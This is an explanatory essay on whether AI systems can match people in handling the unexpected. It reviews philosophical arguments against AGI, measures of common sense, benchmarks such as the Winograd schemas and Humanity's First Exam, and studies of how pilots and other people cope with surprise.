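In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe, who has worked in the AI industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, even with systems that learn, because people and their surroundings are complex systems. By this they mean systems that keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. A computer can only run a mathematical model, and they argue that we can't obtain adequate models of such systems. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares what machines can do with a weather forecast, which reproduces only part of the weather.

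The mathematical core is the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players is

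(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, which is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. Starting with £100, the average holding after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52p. An average taken over many players would badly mislead any one of them about the future.

Machine learning also relies on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, which is a good estimate of future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always produces cases that the sample doesn't represent, so a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance later. They also answer people who cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous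 function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that open-ended behaviour corresponds to any fixed function.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either. A driver's experience is also a limited sample of the past. Near the end of the 2026 paper, they separate people from machines on the premise that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because a driver who reaches the Broomway has had years of experience with water and mud, and has a nervous system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If they only mean preparation for that particular event, the premise is more plausible, but then nothing yet shows that a trained machine can't do the same. Surprises also tend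 to have familiar parts, such as the tide off Foulness, whose times people can predict a year ahead.

The strongest objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that brains are physical, so a computer could in principle simulate one. They reply that this is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's path through the world, not predict an open environment. Their point about measurement is fair, but predicting an open environment is the wrong standard. Nobody's brain can do that, and a machine that reacted exactly as well as one brain would already match a person. Engineers may not need to copy a brain to build such a machine, since evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them.

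The argument's record on predictions is also mixed. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argued that machine-learned models could not be extended to cope with human dialogue. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though Landgrebe and Smith can still call this a partial imitation. In 2026 they accepted that flawed benchmarks don't prove their case, and predicted that constantly renewed tests would show machines failing on sequences that weren't in their training material. Some models can already work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which counts against the strongest form of that prediction.

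### New uses for old things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology that a machine can't improvise. People often recover from a failed plan by improvising with whatever is at hand. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and an engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut with its sharp corner. Biologists and psychologists call such possibilities affordances, meaning what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill, given its goals.

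Roli and colleagues argue, as does *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), that the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure can list them all. One use also cannot be deduced from another, since the fact that a screwdriver makes a good paperweight does not imply that it can crack coconuts. In their account, an algorithm works deductively from a fixed stock of categories, so it can only recombine what its designers put in. They compare this to a box of Lego. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but once someone brings sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can list the possible pieces.

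The argument's weak step is inferring that a machine can't find a new use for an object because nobody can list every use. Nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but a person with a stuck paint tin needs only one that opens it. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's work implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without including falsehoods, yet programs do prove new theorems. Roli and colleagues compare their argument with Gödel's and accept that the statements a formal theory misses are very rare in practice.

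A fixed stock of basic elements is also less restrictive than it sounds. English has only 26 letters, yet people keep writing new things with them. A robot's basic elements might be camera pixels and motor commands, and some combination of motor commands will bring a coconut down on the corner of an engine block even if the designer never thought of it. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* disagrees with Roli and colleagues. It argues that insight into new uses must be computable from the way memories are organised, and proposes a robot that would learn affordances through experience. This is only a design, so it does not yet prove that the robot would improvise as well as a person.

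Roli and colleagues consider robots that learn. Such a robot might bump into the engine block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but nothing would mark this as progress, because the robot's score doesn't rise until the coconut breaks. Programming in the knowledge that hard corners break brittle things would solve this, they say, but then the robot would not have discovered anything new. By that standard people rarely discover anything new either, because a person who opens a coconut this way has been breaking things against other things since infancy. They argue that in deep learning, designers still fix the categories indirectly, through the training, and choose the score that the system is trained to improve.

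The premise about goals may matter more to the biologists than the one about lists. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so some things are good or bad for them. Roli and colleagues think only such a being can see its surroundings as full of opportunities. But a delivery agent can treat a locked gate as an obstacle whether or not it chose to make the delivery. An agent whose goals come from outside may be unable to decide what is worth doing in life, but it could still be able to get a parcel across the water. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion to ordinary computation and leave room for robots built from living cells, while Jaeger (2023) calls true AGI in the current framework "extremely unlikely" rather than impossible.

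### No free lunch, for people either

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning, from the 1990s, shows that every method of learning does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. Because this covers human learning too, the theorem doesn't show that machines can't match people.

Suppose that roads differ only in whether they are surfaced, whether they are lit and whether they appear on the map, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of road. A learner has tried six kinds and knows which of them a van can use. There are four possibilities for the other two: a van can use both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A learner who guesses "both" gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 answers right in the four cases, an average of 1 out of 2. Any other guess gives the same four numbers in a different order. If all four cases are equally likely, a neural network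 and an experienced driver will both average 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The calculation applies to any learner, whatever it is made of. People do better than a coin flip because our world isn't a random choice from all possible worlds. Similar roads usually behave in similar ways, and people assume that they will. Some of their assumptions come from evolution and others from experience. To argue that machines can't match people, a critic would have to show that no machine could have assumptions that fit the world equally well. The theorem doesn't show this, and machines can get their assumptions from sources including their design, their training data and their own trial and error.

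It does imply that no learner, including a superintelligence, can be the best at handling every surprise. Two learners with different assumptions can each beat the other on some surprises. A machine that learned mostly from text might name the Broomway and describe its history, but miss the change in steering that a driver would recognise as a sign that the ground has gone soft.

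## Can common sense be defined so that it can be tested?

The assumptions that let people guess well about an unfamiliar road are a large part of what they call common sense. AI researchers have tried to give machines common sense since the 1950s, and they needed to define it to know whether they had succeeded.

### What people leave unsaid

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program that people could instruct by telling it facts. He said that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and what people tell it (quoted in *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*). Suppose the program knows that a van is on the sand, and someone tells it that the tide is coming in. It should conclude that the van will soon be standing in water. It doesn't need to conclude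 that there will be plankton around the wheels, although that follows too. The definition doesn't specify how wide the class must be or which consequences count as immediate. The natural answer is "the ones a sensible person would draw", but that makes human common sense the standard without defining it.

Later definitions tend to describe a body of knowledge rather than a kind of deduction. Douglas Lenat, who began building a hand-written database of everyday facts in 1984, described common sense as whatever encyclopedia writers would assume their readers already knew, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, describes it as what a typical seven-year-old knows about the world, including objects, animals and other people. He mostly leaves out specialised knowledge, such as the rules of a card game, but it's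 common sense that people play cards for fun.

*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Davis and Gary Marcus, relies heavily on examples. If you stick a pin into a carrot, is the hole in the carrot or in the pin? If a robot waiter picks up a glass and sees that it's broken, should it pour the drink anyway? The broken glass is a small surprise, and a waiter that knows what a glass is for can handle it. One reason Davis and Marcus gave for slow progress was that a few everyday situations come up constantly, while an enormous number come up very rarely. Anyone writing a test will think of the common situations first, but a waiter will meet rare ones fairly often, even if no particular one ever happens twice.

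All these definitions are hard to turn into tests because people don't bother to state common sense, so nobody has a complete list of it. It also varies between groups. Someone who grew up beside the Broomway may think it too obvious to mention that the sands flood, while a seven-year-old in Arizona has no reason to know. And people rarely notice common sense until it's missing. A social media user asked about the Essex driver's common sense because a van was in the sea, but people don't remark on the common sense of drivers who find a bridge closed and go home.

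### Common sense as agreement

A definition of common sense can also be circular, if common sense is what sensible people believe and sensible people are the ones with common sense. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading-group slides, Liu (2024) lists this circularity among the problems with the traditional idea. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, avoided it by surveying people without deciding in advance who was sensible or which claims were true. Participants said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

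Let p be the share of people who agree with a claim. The consensus about it is

c = 2 × |p − ½|,

which is 0 if people are evenly split and 1 if they all agree or all disagree. The awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The claim's "commonsensicality" combines the two:

m = √(c × a).

Multiplying them means that a claim scores highly only if people agree about it and also know that they agree.

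Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed, so p is about 0.864 and the consensus, c, is 2 × 0.364, or about 0.727. All but one of the 22 thought that most people would agree, so a is about 0.955. The claim therefore scores √(0.727 × 0.955) ≈ 0.83. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" scores much lower. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, so c is about 0.143. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted that most people would agree, it would have scored only √0.143 ≈ 0.38.

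The survey covered 4,407 claims from sources including news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and databases built for AI research. Each of 2,046 people, nearly all of them in the United States, rated 50 claims. Plain factual claims about the physical world tended to score highest, and abstract claims about people and society scored lower. On technical topics, people's estimates of what others believed were almost exactly right on average, according to *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from Watts's research group, CSSLab. Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning made no significant difference to a person's common sense score. People who were better at judging what others were thinking scored higher.

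Whiting and Watts also asked how much common sense a whole population shares. They looked for groups of people who gave identical responses to the same set of claims. As CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains, each response combines a person's own view with their prediction about others, so a claim has four possible responses. Having every participant rate every claim would have taken about nine million ratings, and the survey had collected 102,300, or roughly 1%. A statistical model predicted the rest, and the search for matching groups used a sample of 50 claims. About 8% of people matched on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody matched on half of them. Liu reports that even these figures are probably too high, partly because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

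The 8% figure is compatible with high agreement on individual claims. A quarter of 50 claims is about 12. If 81% of people gave the usual response to each of 12 claims, and responses to different claims were independent, only 0.81¹² ≈ 8% would give the usual response to all of them. Two people can therefore agree on most everyday matters even though very few people share the same set of beliefs. That is probably enough agreement for most conversations, but it's a problem for anyone who wants a single answer key.

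The measure fits the everyday idea that common sense is what people take for granted in one another, but it doesn't depend on whether their beliefs are true. If every delivery driver in Essex believed that a van could follow any route shown on a navigation screen, and knew that the others believed it too, the belief would score the maximum of 1. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a belief will help a driver when a bridge closes.

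### Language models take the survey

Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 language models the same claims and questions. A model's consensus score was the share of claims on which its own answer matched the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority's answer. They combined the two scores as before to see where each model fell among the human participants, comparing it with each person only on the 50 claims that person had rated.

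Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus, a leading model when it came out in 2024, beat only about a third of the participants. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller and older model, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best version of GPT-4. The models' scores had no significant correlation with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

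Flan-T5-XXL probably doesn't have more of the common sense needed on a mudflat than Claude 3 Opus, even though it scored higher. Its higher score may be partly because many of the claims are opinions or figures of speech. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80% of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost marks for its own answer, although 9 of the 21 people who rated the claim also disagreed. Almost all the models scored significantly higher on facts and on claims about the physical world. People also agree with each other more on those claims, so this doesn't show that the models would overtake people on them, but it suggests that the overall ranking depends a good deal on which claims the survey includes.

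Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce the spread of human opinion. If a model had a 70% probability of answering "yes", they treated this as 70% of an imaginary population answering "yes", and then scored every claim for that population. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.60, so it was not realistic to expect a perfect match from a model.

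Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is one of the newest, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that common sense varies among people, and that a model can rank above some people and below others.

### How machines beat the Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted questions with clear answers that a machine couldn't dodge. Alan Turing had suggested testing a machine by letting it hold a conversation, but programs had learned to get through conversations with jokes and changes of subject. In 2011, Levesque proposed a test based on pronouns instead, and he developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). The name comes from Terry Winograd, who had used this example in 1972:

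- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

"They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, though either reading is grammatical in both. To choose correctly, a reader seems to need to know that officials refuse permits to prevent trouble, that people try to prevent what they fear, and that a group calling for violence is likely to cause some. Because only one word differs between the sentences, a program that always chooses the first group mentioned will get exactly half of the answers right.

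Levesque and his colleagues wanted schemas that ordinary adults would find easy and that a program couldn't solve by counting how often words appear together. They ruled out, for example, a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could match "it" to the racing car just because "racing car" and "fast" often occur near each other.

At first the test looked as hard as intended. In a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, while guessing would have scored about 45%. Language models then improved quickly. They could answer by substituting each noun for the pronoun and choosing the more probable sentence. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% this way in early 2019. Later that year, the model RoBERTa reached 90% after extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. People usually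 score a little above 90%.

Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), a group including Davis, Marcus and Morgenstern accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that this showed common sense in general. People seem to need common sense to solve the schemas, but a machine may solve them without it.

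In *Back to Square One* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues looked for other ways models could score well without common sense. They gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowers a random guesser's expected score from 50% to 25%. They also tested models without extra training on similar problems. With both changes, popular models did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the apparent progress came from the extra training.

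That criticism applies to the models of the time. Today's models routinely resolve pronouns like these while doing other work, and they can usually explain their choice. The schemas no longer provide much evidence either way, partly because they have been on the internet for years and later models have probably seen them in training. Scoring related questions together remains more useful.

Researchers meanwhile moved on to larger sets of multiple-choice questions, such as CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, both from 2019. Some of the answer keys were unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits of commonsense benchmarks in which independent raters often disagreed about the right answer and relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. If a quarter of a test's key is wrong, someone with perfect judgement will score 75%, and a model that scores 95% must have learned to reproduce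 most of the mistakes. On other questions, sensible people disagree, so more than one answer is reasonable.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of questions that almost anyone would expect a leading model to get right. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer such questions correctly every time. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

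Kelly's team began with posts on X and Reddit about elementary mistakes by new models. They used these and other examples to identify 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting instruction, and then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question had to pass three checks: "simplicity" (the task and the mistake are easy to explain), "relatability" (people can solve it without expert knowledge) and "shock value" (a leading model's failure looks absurd). At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. This left 321 questions. The finished test has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts, and covers 20 of the skills.

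Only four of the families, or 16 prompts, are in the category for common sense and physical reasoning, which covers things like gravity and the fact that objects still exist when nobody can see them. The category for following strict instructions has 52 prompts, and the one for manipulating symbols by rule has 32. Common sense may help with many of the other prompts, but the test mainly measures reliability on easy questions.

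Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, a measure called pass@1. All five reached 100% when they could try several times and needed to succeed only once. When they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four attempts, they completed between 80.5% and 92.4% of the families, with an average of 85.8%. The weakest model's score fell by about 80 percentage points when the test required success every time instead of once.

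Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions in text and symbols. Someone who can't see the steam clearly won't count the mugs correctly by thinking harder, and the same seems to be true of a model. A model that miscounts the mugs may still have all the knowledge a seven-year-old has about mugs. Poor perception matters more for a van with cameras than for a written test of common sense, because the van has to tell wet sand from tarmac before it can use any knowledge of tides.

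The exam asks separate questions and doesn't let models use tools, so that the results reflect the model rather than the software around it. An agent, by contrast, has to get many steps right in a row. If it judged each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so this figure illustrates the risk in long tasks but doesn't predict how often agents will complete them.

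### Do the failures cluster?

A family requires 4 × 4 = 16 correct answers. If a model were right 98% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would complete

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%

of the families. At 96%, it would complete only 52%. All five of the best models did better than that. The lowest of their results, 80.5%, is above the 72% expected from the highest pass@1 in the group. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a true pass@1 of 98.5% would give only 79%.

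The failures do cluster within families. A model that is right 98% of the time gets about 44 answers wrong in 2,176 attempts (four at each of the 544 prompts). If these errors were scattered at random, they would spoil about 38 of the 136 families. The best family score in the group, 92.4%, corresponds to only about 10 spoiled families.

One simple pattern would produce figures close to the best ones. Suppose a model always succeeds on 92% of the families and is right three times out of four on the other 8%. Its pass@1 is then

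0.92 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.98.

It completes almost none of the difficult families, since 0.75¹⁶ is about 1%, and its family score is therefore about 92%. It would also nearly always answer a difficult prompt correctly at least once in four attempts. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but the example shows how a model can do a task and still be unreliable at it.

A model whose errors cluster is easier to manage if users know where its weak spots are. A company could, for example, stop using the model to count overlapping objects and trust it with the rest. Unexpected developments are harder to plan for, because nobody may know whether one falls in a weak spot until the model gets it wrong. A second attempt isn't always possible either, for example when a self-driving van misjudges the sand.

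### Choosing questions that models get wrong

The test deliberately contains questions that models have failed. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it means that an error rate of 2% to 4% on the test can't be used to estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly's team threw out simple questions that the five models always answered correctly, and there may have been a great many of these.

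The selection can also let in questions that aren't weak spots. If each attempt at a question has a 99% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts (five models with four attempts each) is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. Nearly one in five such questions would get through this check by bad luck, and the same models would do better on them the next time. That could explain some of the improvement since the summer, though real improvement in the models probably explains some of it too. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions "significant progress" on the test over six months.

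Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) selected questions in a similar way for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard academic questions. They rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low initial scores. Google is now inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December. If the exam keeps replacing solved questions with unsolved ones, models could become steadily more reliable without their scores rising.

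Selecting questions for "shock value" adds a bias that matters more for a comparison with people. It favours questions on which a model does much worse than its other abilities would suggest. Someone could build the opposite test from simple questions that people get wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A test full of such questions and mental three-digit multiplication would make people look very unreliable. Neither test would show whether people or models cope better with ordinary life.

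### Would people pass under the same rule?

Kelly and colleagues describe their questions as ones that a majority of people can complete, but they hold models to a much higher standard. A question that 60% of people could answer would fit that description, but a model that succeeded 60% of the time would almost never get every question in a family right. The headline results don't include a human score under this all-or-nothing rule, so they can't establish that the models are less reliable than people.

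Someone who gets 99% of these questions right and makes the occasional random slip, perhaps by misreading a word or losing count, would complete 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% of the families. That is almost the same as the average of 85.8% for the five best models. Someone who slipped once in a thousand questions would complete 98%. How well people would actually do depends on how tired they are, how much time they have and whether they care about the result.

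An earlier test, ReliabilityBench, did collect human results. It has 401 questions, each worded 27 ways, and 189 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). The test records human success rates but no details about individual participants, so researchers can't compare a model with, say, only the older participants. A success rate for each question also doesn't show how often the same person would get every version right.

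It would be difficult to give people exactly the same exam as the models, because a model can start each attempt with no memory of the last one, while a person who has just counted the mugs will remember the answer. Researchers could space the attempts over several weeks or show people only new variants. Even then, human errors would also cluster. Someone who takes "in the forefront" to mean the nearest row will probably count the wrong mugs every time, and a colour-blind person could fail the neon sign question on all 16 attempts.

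## How well do people react to the unexpected?

To test whether a human-level AI would handle surprises at least as well as people, we need a measure of how well people handle them. Nobody has one for surprises in general, but researchers have measured, for example, how airline pilots respond when their plane suddenly loses lift, how radiologists respond to something absurd on a scan, and how people play a video game that makes no sense.

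### Pilots in a simulator

Airline pilots train for emergencies throughout their careers, so they are a demanding standard. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). The pilots faced an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, the pilots responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when these events surprised them. Pilots train for all three events, so the difficulty was in using what they knew.

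In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours and had just practised recovering from eight emergencies. The experimenters told them that one stall would come after they passed a landmark. Before the other, the experimenters led them to believe that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of motion. They then asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and stalled the plane while he was looking at the scale.

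To recover from a stall, a pilot first pushes the nose down, even if the plane is already losing height. In a test by Landman and colleagues, 16 of 20 pilots began correctly when they expected the stall, compared with 6 when they didn't. The researchers checked four parts of the procedure for each pilot, and the pilots passed 46 of the 80 checks with a warning and 20 of 80 without. When surprised, they took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, though looking away at the sickness scale probably caused some of the delay. Surprise left 14 pilots following the procedure less well, and none following it better. Yet all 20 recovered safely, and on average they lost only about 190 more feet of height when surprised.

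Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues found a similar mixture of poor technique and good outcomes in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*. They told 45 airline pilots to expect a practice approach to an airport in Washington, then stalled the simulated plane with a tailwind that rose to 74 knots in five seconds. All 45 recovered, but only 10 fully followed the procedure from their briefing, and only 19 kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. One pilot, who started about 1,950 feet above the ground, rolled the plane to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. The experiment had no version in which the pilots expected the stall, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes were due to surprise.

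The pilots in that experiment score 100% if the test counts every recovery, but 22% if it counts only those that followed the correct procedure. An AI that followed the procedure perfectly in 90% of stalls and crashed in the rest would do much better than the pilots on procedure but much worse on recovery. Recovery should matter more to passengers, but poor technique could be fatal if the stall began 500 feet lower.

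Trained people sometimes respond wrongly in real emergencies. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Clarence Center, New York. When the plane unexpectedly stalled, its two trained pilots pulled back on the controls and overrode a simple automatic safety system that had responded correctly.

Such accidents are very rare. The same paper gives a recent rate of 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, or about one in seven million. But that rate, like a crash rate for drivers, includes many trips on which nothing unexpected happens, and it is low partly because of good aircraft design.

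### Looking straight at a gorilla

People can't react to something they don't notice. In 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a short video and count how often the players in white passed a basketball. About halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked across the scene. Half of the viewers never noticed, according to National Geographic. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else.

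Counting passes was a new task for those viewers, so experts at a familiar task might do better. To test this, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. In the last set of scans, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists (83%) didn't see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

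With a sample of 24, the true share of radiologists who would miss the gorilla could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. It is also unclear how much the miss should count against them. National Geographic's writer argued that this narrow attention is what makes expert radiologists useful. A gorilla on a lung scan has no medical meaning, and a program that flagged every odd shape might find the gorilla each time but be a worse radiologist. The experiment shows that experts can overlook a very large, unexpected object, but not how often they overlook one that matters to the patient.

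### When a game stops making sense

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on prior knowledge in a new task. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They recruited players online and told them which keyboard keys to use, but not the goal. They then changed the pictures while keeping the rules and the shortest route the same, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people.

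| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block opened another. In the hardest version, the players' movements were almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Dubey and colleagues also made a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times but still found this one extremely hard.

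People also played a smaller game with and without helpful pictures. They needed about 3,000 actions with the pictures and 6,500 without them, while a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million for either version. People were about 1,300 times as efficient as the program when their knowledge applied and still about 600 times as efficient when much of it didn't. The second figure is probably fairer for an unexpected situation, although the players still knew how games usually work. Both figures are weak evidence about current language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text and so start with a good deal of human knowledge.

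### What helps and what hurts

Prior knowledge helps only when it fits the situation. Players took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, so wrong expectations were worse than having few expectations. Dubey and colleagues also tested 30 people on a very simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

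Pilots can get stuck on a first explanation too. Landman and colleagues suggest that people interpret events through a "frame", a set of connected ideas about what is going on, and have to replace it when events no longer fit, which takes effort. One of their pilots said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch". The Essex driver may have had a similar difficulty if he still thought of the journey as a road trip after the road had given way to beach.

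Startle also slows people down. It is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden or threatening, whereas surprise is a mismatch between events and expectations. A clap of thunder in a storm can startle a pilot without being surprising. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate their effects. They had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while listening to numbers and clicking once for odd ones and twice for even ones. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with a delay of about 0.05 seconds per click, and surprise had no clear effect of its own.

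Even the most startled pilots would have been only about 0.2 seconds slower than the calmest. An engine failure, which the pilots had to counteract by hand, added about 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, after allowing for startle and surprise. Workload seems to have mattered at least as much as startle, though people who know they are in a simulator are probably less frightened than they would be in the air. More experienced pilots slowed down less.

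Time pressure makes all this worse because people have less time to drop a wrong explanation. *Negative transfer of training* raises the related concern that pilots often practice stalls in a simulator at their own pace, but can't choose the pace in a real stall.

Training can help, but it can't cover everything. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that modern aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. Pilots can, however, practise with more variety. In one simulator experiment, ten airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a mixed order without knowing what would go wrong, while ten others practised the same kinds of failure in predictable blocks. When all of them then faced a new combination of the two failures, nine of the ten with varied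 practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. The varied practice made no clear difference when the surprise was a faulty speed display, which neither group had practised. It prepared pilots for new versions of familiar problems, but the experiment didn't show that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

People can also ask for help, which they couldn't do in most of these experiments. An airline pilot normally has a colleague in the next seat and a controller on the radio. The Essex driver could have phoned the depot or found someone who knew the tides. So experiments on people working alone may underestimate how well people cope in ordinary life, at least when they have more than a few seconds to respond.

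### Compared with whom?

Whether an AI handles the unexpected as well as people do also depends on which people it is compared with. The median adult can't fly a plane, so beating that standard at recovering from stalls wouldn't make an AI much use to an airline. The right comparison for that job is a trained pilot, though an ordinary driver is good enough for dealing with a closed road.

A group is harder to beat than its members. Suppose that three people each solve 70% of the tasks in a test, and that their successes are independent. All three fail on 0.3³ = 2.7% of the tasks, so at least one of them succeeds on

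1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%.

An AI that solved 85% of the tasks would have solved many more than any one of the three people, but far fewer than the three solved between them. When a test's designers say that people can solve every task, as ARC Prize does of ARC-AGI, they may mean only that at least one person in a group solved each task.

The 97.3% figure also assumes that the group can tell which answer is right. That is easy when the task is to get a van out of the mud, because everyone can see whether it has moved. It is harder when three radiologists disagree about a scan. If the three people in the example have to take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, they are right when all three or exactly two of them are right:

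0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

The AI with 85% now beats the group as well.

People's successes are rarely independent either, because some tasks are hard for everyone. If each person solves 95% of an easy half of the test and 45% of a hard half, the individual average is still 70%, but the chance that at least one of the three succeeds drops to about 92%. If everyone fails the same 30% of tasks, the group does no better than one person. Two pilots in a cockpit see the same instruments and hear the same alarm, so they can easily settle on the same wrong explanation. In a study by Gillen, nine airline crews without special training faced failures like those that preceded the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they scored an average of 2.67 out of 5, where 3 met the official standard for airline pilots. With only nine crews, the shortfall could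 be chance, but having two pilots didn't guarantee a good response.

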